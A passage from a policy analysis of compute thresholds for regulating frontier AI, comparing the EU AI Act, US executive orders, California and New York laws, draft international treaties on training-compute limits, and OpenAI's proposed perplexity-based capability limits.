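The drawback of that freedom is that guidelines do not bind companies or courts. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as the Commission's interpretation, which will guide enforcement. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, notes that they offer indicative criteria rather than an exhaustive method. A company can challenge the counting rules in court, but the figure in Article 51(2) binds it. The Commission cannot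 use guidelines to change that figure from 10^25 to 10^26.

### Whether to raise, keep or replace the threshold

The best argument for a higher threshold is that the AI Office has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Several of these models come from the same company and share much of their testing, so the work grows more slowly than the number of models. But each notification and rebuttal takes time that the unit could spend on the most capable systems.

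In a recital of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council instead asked the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Hiring would help at any threshold, but it could hardly keep pace for long if the number of covered models kept growing at the forecast rate. The companies that the office supervises also compete for technical specialists.

The burden on smaller firms is a weaker argument, though it is getting stronger. At 40% utilisation, an Nvidia H100 chip would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $17 million, before salaries and failed experiments, compared with about $170 million for 10^26 operations. A typical start-up could not afford $17 million, but a company far smaller than OpenAI or Google might. As chips improve, the current threshold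 will cover smaller companies, for which a safety team takes up a larger share of the budget.

The main reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that developers need less compute over time to reach the same capability. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, another developer could match it a year later with 5 × 10^25. If the threshold were 10^26, the presumption would apply to Grok 4 but not to the second model, although both would be equally capable. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a twofold annual improvement would bring the second model below 10^26 in about two and a half years.

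The present rules also make it easier to correct the mistake of covering a model that should be exempt than the mistake of missing one that should be covered. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold knows this and can argue for an exemption, but if a risky model falls below the threshold, the Commission or the Scientific Panel has to notice the risk first. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties already depend on what providers report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute use and test results.

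Legal certainty is a weaker reason to keep the present threshold than it seems, because companies have known since July 2025 that the threshold might change. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether the extra duties will still apply when the model is ready. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by announcing review dates and a notice period, even if a review left the threshold unchanged.

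Replacing compute with capability tests would fit the Act's purpose better, since capability is already the legal criterion and compute only creates a presumption about it. However, capability tests are reliable only after training, when the provider should already have notified the Commission. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators", but this does not clearly include abolishing the compute presumption, which would probably require ordinary legislation. The Commission could add official benchmarks alongside the compute threshold now, which would give providers below the threshold a definite standard to measure themselves against.

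A higher threshold would be reasonable if the Commission also added benchmarks, clarified the designation criteria and used its power to designate. It could make all the legal changes by delegated act and send them to Parliament and the Council together. Raising the threshold alone would be a mistake while designation remains untested, because the Commission would be replacing an automatic presumption with a power that it may not have the staff or criteria to use.

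Delay also makes it harder to choose a new threshold. If the Commission began its consultation at the AI Board's next meeting, due in early March 2027, a new threshold would take effect in about October on the ordinary timetable. By then, on Epoch AI's middle forecast, even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more models than the JRC study's target of 10 to 20.

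## Compute thresholds in US executive orders and state laws

Four American measures since 2023 have used the figure of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They differ in who may change it.

| Measure | Trigger | Who may change the compute figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
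| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, with a board's approval | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, and possibly a new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |

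### The interim figure in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary also had to define which models and computing clusters the reporting requirement covered, and then update the definition "as needed on a regular basis".

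Until the Secretary acted, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40% utilisation, so the cluster threshold was fairly consistent with the general model threshold.

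Commerce could have replaced these numbers without a vote in Congress, but it never did. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept 10^26 as the threshold for models. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the interim figure after less than 15 months.

Another order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, directed agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. A finished rule might have survived for a while, because an agency has to repeal a regulation separately. The 10^26 control on model weights survived this way, but it was not enforced, and an unenforced rule gives the government no information about training runs.

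Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in 2026, selects models by a different method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Companies can then volunteer to let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials can update a classified test without publishing a rule. But outsiders can't check the result and, as with other capability tests, developers can't know it before training. Those drawbacks would matter much more if companies faced penalties for failing to submit a model.

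### SB 1047 and its yearly revision

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess severe risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The bill's text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

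From 1 January 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures for both initial training and fine-tuning, issuing regulations by that date and updating them every year afterwards. It would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models judged likely to cause severe harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would then have had to approve each change. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

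This addresses the main weakness of the EU's procedure, which sets no date for a review. But the agency could change only the compute figures, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute and rose with inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this limit in an analysis to reassure smaller companies that only future legislation could alter the $100 million floor.

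The $100 million floor would have severely limited the agency's power to tighten the rule. At the illustrative chip price used above for the EU threshold, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered the compute figure to 10^25, but the rule still would not have covered a newly trained model unless its developer used nearly six times that much compute. If compute became ten times cheaper, $100 million would buy about 5.8 × 10^26 operations, and the original figure of 10^26 would no longer have any effect on new models.

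Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a key question was whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

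Newsom did not mention that the bill required an agency to update the compute figures every year. Those updates would have addressed part of his complaint about keeping pace, but they would have done little to cover small, dangerous models because the agency could not lower the cost floor.

### SB 53 and its yearly recommendations

Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter law, exactly a year after the veto. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A *large frontier developer*, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing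 catastrophic risks.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's analysis (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

In place of the Attorney General's power, the law gives the Department of Technology a duty to advise. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider:

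- similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

These criteria favour compute over capability tests. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

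The first review had begun but had produced no public recommendations by early December 2026. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026. In August, the state's register of official reports, California Agency Reports, listed no filing for the January deadline under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

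Even a prompt recommendation would take time to become law, and the legislature does not have to vote on it. A bill introduced early in 2027 and passed that autumn would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used for the largest training runs would increase about fivefold during that year. Legislators could make the bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

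SB 53 also leaves out many of the models Newsom mentioned in his veto. A small model is below the threshold, and a specialised biological model may not count as general-purpose at any size. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after SB 53 passed that the law did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American ones.

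California may soon rely less on the threshold. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards for all AI companies, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are separate from the review of definitions. About two weeks later, the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

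Another proposal, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would restore the power to change the figure by regulation. One of the tests in this proposed ballot measure, published by the state's Attorney General, is 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. According to JD Supra, that version applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute to train from a larger model.

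The distillation test was meant to cover distilled models that a compute threshold usually misses. At the same illustrative price, $5 million buys about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, so the law could have covered a distilled model trained with less than 3% of 10^26 operations. The final definition is close to California's and appears to have no separate distillation test. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

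The amended act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It is unclear whether that authority extends to the 10^26 threshold. An agency normally can't use general rulemaking authority to change a number in a statute, so changing the threshold would take another law unless the act expressly allows the office to do it.

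New York has also shown that a legislature can change a threshold quickly. Members introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, 80 days later. But she and the legislative leaders had already agreed on the changes when she signed the original act. A proposal to make the threshold stricter over industry objections would probably take much longer.

### Revenue tests and cheaper compute

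A test based on training cost exempts more models as compute becomes cheaper. A revenue test works differently because a company's revenue does not fall with the price of chips. The table compares four hypothetical developers that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Training cost | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
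| Established AI company | $2 billion | $170 million | Covered | Heavier duties |
| Start-up, once compute is ten times cheaper | $50 million | $17 million | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Carmaker, once compute is ten times cheaper | $20 billion | $17 million | Exempt | Heavier duties |
| Laboratory funded by investors | None | $500 million | Covered | Lighter duties |

Falling prices will bring more start-ups above 10^26 operations, but those with modest revenue will only have to publish basic information and report incidents. This limits the burden on them when the threshold has become too low. The EU AI Act has no comparable revenue test, so a small provider above its threshold normally faces all the duties.

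SB 53's heavier duties could apply to the carmaker because the law counts all of a company's revenue, whatever the source, and adds that of its affiliates. This stops a large company from avoiding the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. It also means that banks, retailers and manufacturers could face the duties once they can cheaply train a model of this size themselves, even if the model is years behind the frontier. Merely using someone else's model would not trigger them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law likewise does not cover companies that only deploy other developers' models or build applications on them.

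The more serious gap concerns investor-funded laboratories. Such a laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and neither state would require it to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a laboratory that started selling successfully in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028. A state could fix this by applying the heavier duties to any developer that exceeds either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. Cheaper compute would weaken the spending threshold over time but not the revenue threshold.

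### An agency's power or a number in a statute

An executive order lets an agency change a compute threshold quickly, but the next president can revoke both the threshold and the agency's power to change it. A threshold written into state law remains in force when a new governor takes office, until legislators agree on a new one. The federal government has dropped both of its measures that used a threshold of 10^26 operations, while California and New York have kept that figure, which they took from federal policy.

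SB 1047 would have avoided much of this trade-off by putting the agency's power in a statute. A new governor could not have cancelled that power by order, and the agency would have had to use it every year.

Opponents had some reason to resist such a power. A company that accepts a law covering a few large developers may find a year later that an agency has extended it to many smaller ones. The legislature also gives up some control over whom the law covers.

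Letting an agency change the compute threshold is easier to defend under SB 53 than it was under SB 1047, because a developer covered by mistake would mainly have to publish documents. Yet California's legislature included this power when it passed SB 1047, which imposed heavier duties, and removed it from SB 53. The legislature could reasonably restore the power within limits, for example by letting the Department of Technology set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations after each yearly review. Companies would know the possible range in advance, and legislators would still decide any change beyond it.

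### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress can also override state statutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state AI regulation in late 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and states have continued to legislate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

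In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states from making or enforcing laws on AI development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had passed either proposal.

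If a temporary ban on state laws stopped states from amending them as well as enforcing them, California and New York would resume enforcement after three years with the same 10^26 threshold. By then, at fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would use 125 times as much compute as when the ban began.

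## Proposals for an international AI body that could revise thresholds

No treaty limits the compute that developers may use to train AI models. Researchers have drafted several such treaties since 2023, and most would let an international body change the limit after states had joined. No government has adopted any of them, so their procedures are untested. Readers can still apply each draft to a hypothetical case to see who could change the limit and who could block a change.

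### The treaty published with the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building artificial superintelligence with methods like today's would cause human extinction. The book's online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, but would not have to report smaller runs. A reported run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could give itself more time.

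A Director-General heads the agency's technical staff and proposes changes to these figures, and a 15-member Executive Council decides on them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the conference of all the parties elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can also immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that governments must place under monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. Such a change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. No member has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to set a new threshold for every party.

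Changing the treaty's purposes or voting rules is much harder because it requires a formal amendment, which any one party can block by rejecting it within 90 days.

### The version led by the United States and China

MIRI's revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), keeps the same FLOP limits and thirty-day emergency power, but its Executive Council starts with only two members, the US and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries can join the agreement and recommend changes, but they have no vote on the thresholds unless the two founders admit them to the council.

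Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the coalition, also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list, which the technical body maintains.

Both MIRI drafts restrict research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a compute limit can't last without it, because more efficient training would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. The research ban is meant to keep the compute threshold usable for longer, so the body would have to revise it less often.

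### Designs that revise the limit in other ways

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, relies instead on lowering the limit. It also proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation of models above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds, which are expected to fall as algorithms improve. The draft includes no formula or rate for lowering them, and no voting rule. The parties would also negotiate to create an agency, which would then take over adjusting both thresholds. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), likewise proposes that signatories meet at least once a year to discuss changing the limit.

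*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would regulate large models without banning them. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada, would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. The proposal does not specify how the institutes would make decisions together or whether one could block the others.

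### When smaller runs become dangerous

Suppose tests show that a new training method makes a model trained with 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used to be. To keep the same protection, every compute limit would have to fall tenfold. In the MIRI drafts, the ban would then start at 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of older models would be 10^22, and monitoring would begin at 10^21.

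| Design | Day 0 | Day 30 and after | Who can block a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Director-General lowers the limits | Old limits return unless the council approves the change | Half of the council members voting |
| Scher and colleagues | Director-General lowers the limits | Old limits return unless the US and China both approve the change | Either the US or China |
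| Miotti | No international body can act | The parties review the limit at their next yearly conference | Unclear, as there is no voting rule |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes can lower the threshold | The new threshold stays until the institutes revise it | Unclear, as there is no voting rule |

Under the two MIRI drafts, an emergency cut in the compute limit lapses on day 30 if the council has not acted, for example because it is deadlocked. Developers can then use 10^23 FLOP or more again, even though nobody has shown that the new method is safe. Under the 1961 drug convention, by contrast, provisional control lasts until the final decision. An emergency cut in the compute limit could likewise stay in force until the council voted to lift it.

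The change also might not last thirty days under the American and Chinese version. One clause keeps an emergency change in effect for that period, but another gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". China or the US might therefore be able to cancel the change on its first day.

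A veto would do less damage than it appears to from the table, because both drafts include other ways to stop a run. In the American and Chinese version, inspectors from either country can refuse to approve any new run above 10^22 FLOP. The new method would also not be on the approved list. If China vetoed the lower threshold, American inspectors could still refuse each run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

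The treaty published with the book has no such inspectors, but its agency can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. This power has no thirty-day limit and needs no council vote. An agency that lost the vote on day 30 could therefore pause every reported run using the new method, which is useful in the case above but also lets the agency bypass the council.

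Under Miotti's draft, states would have to rely on their own laws and emergency plans until the next conference, which could be almost a year away. A government could set a lower limit at home, but other governments would not have to adopt it. The treaty would also require governments to be able to halt a dangerous run quickly.

The safety institutes would have the most freedom. They could add the new method as a criterion without changing the compute threshold, so developers using older methods would not be affected. A mistake would also matter less, because a lower threshold would lead to more audits rather than a ban.

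### Runs under way and finished models

Suppose a developer has reported a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and has completed 2 × 10^23 when the Director-General lowers the limit to 10^23. Neither MIRI draft has a transitional rule for runs already under way. The nearest provision requires a government that discovers a run above the threshold to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. A run that was legal when it began would probably have to stop under this provision.

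Stopping the training run might come too late, because if the developer was using the new method, the half-trained model has already passed the new danger level. The agency can demand a copy for testing, but neither draft requires the developer to delete the model. It is also unclear whether the developer would still need approval to resume training if the lower limit lapses on day 30.

Models finished before day 0 are a harder problem. The MIRI drafts ban training, so a developer could keep using a model finished a week earlier, subject to any limits on further training. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. Miotti's treaty bans developing, possessing or using systems above its limit, so lowering that limit would immediately outlaw finished models, including many unrelated to the new method.

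### Smaller clusters also become dangerous

Changing the FLOP threshold would not be enough, because governments would enforce it by monitoring chips. Both MIRI drafts allow clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, secretly training a model with 10^24 FLOP would take about two years, which gives inspectors and informants time to notice. With the new method, training an equally dangerous model would take about ten weeks.

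To restore the two-year margin, the Director-General would have to cut the cluster limit tenfold, to 1.6 H100s. Any two such chips connected together would then have to be kept in a monitored facility. The Director-General can order this cut on day 0, but governments would then have to find many small sets of chips. The drafts give them 120 days to locate the larger clusters when the treaty first takes effect, so a thirty-day order would expire long before they had found the smaller ones. Few owners would hand over chips if the rule might lapse within the month.

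A sudden cut in the threshold would also reveal that somebody had found a much more efficient way to train models, which could encourage others to look for it. A pause order to the few developers that had reported using the method would reveal less.

### A request to raise the limit

Suppose a government asks to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP because its researchers believe they can keep larger models safe. Under the treaty published with the book, it would first have to persuade the Director-General to propose the change. If all 15 council members voted, eight could then approve it, even if the US, China or any other country objected.

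The same treaty requires a two-thirds majority to let a single project, such as a medical model, exceed the limit under supervision, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone. This seems to be a drafting mistake, because eight votes would be enough to raise the limit worldwide but not to grant an exception for one medical project.

In the American and Chinese version, both countries must consent to raising the limit. Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. The requirement protects well while the two governments disagree, but if both want larger models, they can raise the limit without any other country's consent, exposing every other party to any resulting risk.

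Neither draft clearly restricts the emergency power to lowering the limit. A Director-General might raise it after deciding that a rival outside the treaty was catching up and that keeping the old limit was itself a security risk. Thirty days would be enough time to train a model above the old limit, since 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The model would still exist after the limit returned to 10^24. A treaty should therefore allow emergency changes only if they lower the limit.

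Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what conditions should be met before states relax a compute limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveys sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. A limit on AI needs clearer conditions, because its supporters generally want to lift it once development is safe.

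Conditions for lifting the limit that are easier to check tend to be less accurate indicators of safety. A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A period without serious AI incidents is also fairly easy to check, but a good record with smaller models is weak evidence about larger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

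Finke also doubts that states would let an expert council make the decision alone. A government might worry more than the experts about unemployment, or less about losing control of AI, and would see the council's decision as a loss of sovereignty. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

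This gives governments more control than the MIRI drafts do, but it helps those who want a higher limit. A state that disliked the restrictions could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that consent from a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. That would reduce the problem but bring back the dispute over who belongs to the group.

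### Consent to future rules

A government that joined either MIRI treaty would agree in advance to future changes in the thresholds. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly agreed to a procedure that could add chemicals to its schedules against their wishes, and they used it to add the Novichoks in 2019. But hardly anyone had a legitimate use for Novichoks, whereas a tenfold cut in the training compute threshold would affect companies and laboratories in many countries. Any party to the chemical convention can also send a disputed change to the full conference, while the MIRI drafts leave the decision to the council.

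Withdrawal would not work as an opt-out under either MIRI draft, because both require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms make sense if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, but they will make governments much more careful about what they sign. Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. He recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

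A treaty could reduce this problem by letting the council set the ban's threshold within a fixed range, for example between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and requiring an amendment to go outside it. Parliaments would then know the strictest rule they were accepting. The range would cover the tenfold cut in the case above, but perhaps not two more.

### Domestic law on delegation

A Director-General's order would also have to bind companies, and national constitutions limit how far a government can hand lawmaking to an international body. A US appeals court considered a similar question in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), after the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had made decisions about exemptions for a pesticide. The US had ratified the treaty before those decisions were made. The court held that they were not law that American courts could enforce, and that treating them as law would raise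 serious constitutional questions about delegation.

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by authorising a US agency to adopt each new threshold as a domestic rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security can already change export controls within days. But the agency would decide whether to adopt each threshold, so an emergency order from the Director-General would in practice need American agreement on day 0 as well as on day 30.

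Even in the fastest realistic case, the EU would take nearly three months to change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, so a thirty-day change would expire before the EU had adopted it. Governments would have to pass laws in advance requiring developers to follow whatever international threshold is in force. Canada's law on chemical weapons now works roughly this way, but a parliament would accept this arrangement more readily for nerve agents than for an industry it hopes to expand.

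### The lack of evidence for any number

Scher and colleagues call their proposed thresholds guesses that need further study. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals and found that the level at which international regulation would begin ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000.

MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and that a limit set too high could be fatal. It therefore chose a limit slightly below the models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If MIRI is right about the danger, this is a reasonable way to choose the first limit. It is much less helpful for choosing the next one, because a Director-General who always preferred the safer figure would have no reason to stop lowering it.

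Under both MIRI drafts, the agency can test models from the monitored range and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change. Neither draft sets a written standard for that decision, such as the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria for pollutants. One possible rule would lower the limits when a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a set of older 10^24 FLOP models on agreed tests of dangerous abilities.

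Such a rule would depend on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word a question can greatly change a model's score. With tests, a government would still have something specific to dispute. Under the present drafts, it could only dispute the Director-General's judgment that there was a security risk.

### Control by the strongest members

Scher and colleagues openly give the US and China most of the power. They argue that no agreement can work without both countries, that a small council makes the rules easier to change, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. The last point is a serious problem for the 15-member council, where eight smaller countries could impose a limit on the two that train most of the frontier models. Those two might refuse to join, or join and ignore the limit.

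The two-country council has the opposite weakness. A laboratory in France or India would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for every run above 10^22 FLOP, even though American and Chinese companies would be competing with it. Both governments must also agree to appoint or remove the Director-General. If the Director-General began to favour China, the US could veto individual decisions but could not dismiss the Director-General without China's consent.

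Safety institutes are government bodies too, so they may not be more neutral. Scholefield and colleagues think their proposed treaty must include both the US and China to be effective. Without a voting rule, the institutes could reach the same deadlock at a more technical level.

### Errors made in haste

Some emergency orders will be false alarms. Tests might overstate what the new method can do, or the method might help only on a narrow set of tasks. The thirty-day limit is meant to reduce the effect of such mistakes, but neither MIRI draft prevents the Director-General from reissuing the same order as soon as it expires.

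Under these treaties, mistakenly lowering a threshold would waste fairly little computing. At the illustrative chip price used for the EU threshold, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million, which is roughly the most a developer could lose on one legal run. Delays to useful work, such as medical research, could cost more. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, one interrupted run could waste up to $170 million, and governments would want more evidence before letting one official stop it.

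A mistaken increase in a threshold can't be undone the way a mistaken cut can, because a model trained under the higher threshold may be copied or stolen before anyone discovers the error. This is a good reason to make cuts fast, with the council reviewing them later, and increases slow, with a large majority and published evidence required.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government proposal came close to these drafts. Canada has promoted a new institution most actively, proposing a global Technology Stability Board. By September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a safety organisation with his counterparts (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board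 is urgent*).

As of early December, nothing public indicated that the board would have the power to set or revise a compute threshold. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body coordinates financial regulators and recommends standards, but its decisions do not bind its members. If the AI board followed the same model, it could recommend a new threshold, and each government would decide whether to adopt it. Governments could join such a board more easily, but it would respond much more slowly in an emergency.

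Finland and Norway have backed an initiative for an international monitoring body. Such a body could collect the information on training runs needed for any later decision to change a threshold, but monitoring alone would not give it the power to make that change. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He did not specify that oversight's powers or propose a body to revise thresholds.

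The American position is the main obstacle to a body that could do more than make recommendations. In September, Canada and 19 other countries called for stricter oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly, while the US rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A body that only makes recommendations could begin without the US, but the MIRI agreement could not because the US is one of its two founding council members.

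### OpenAI's perplexity limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The companies would therefore change the limits by agreement, and the proposal gives no international body the power to revise them.

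The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The usual formula takes the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of those probabilities)

A lower figure means better prediction. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published figures for the company's models, summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the model at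 0.76 gave it about 47%.

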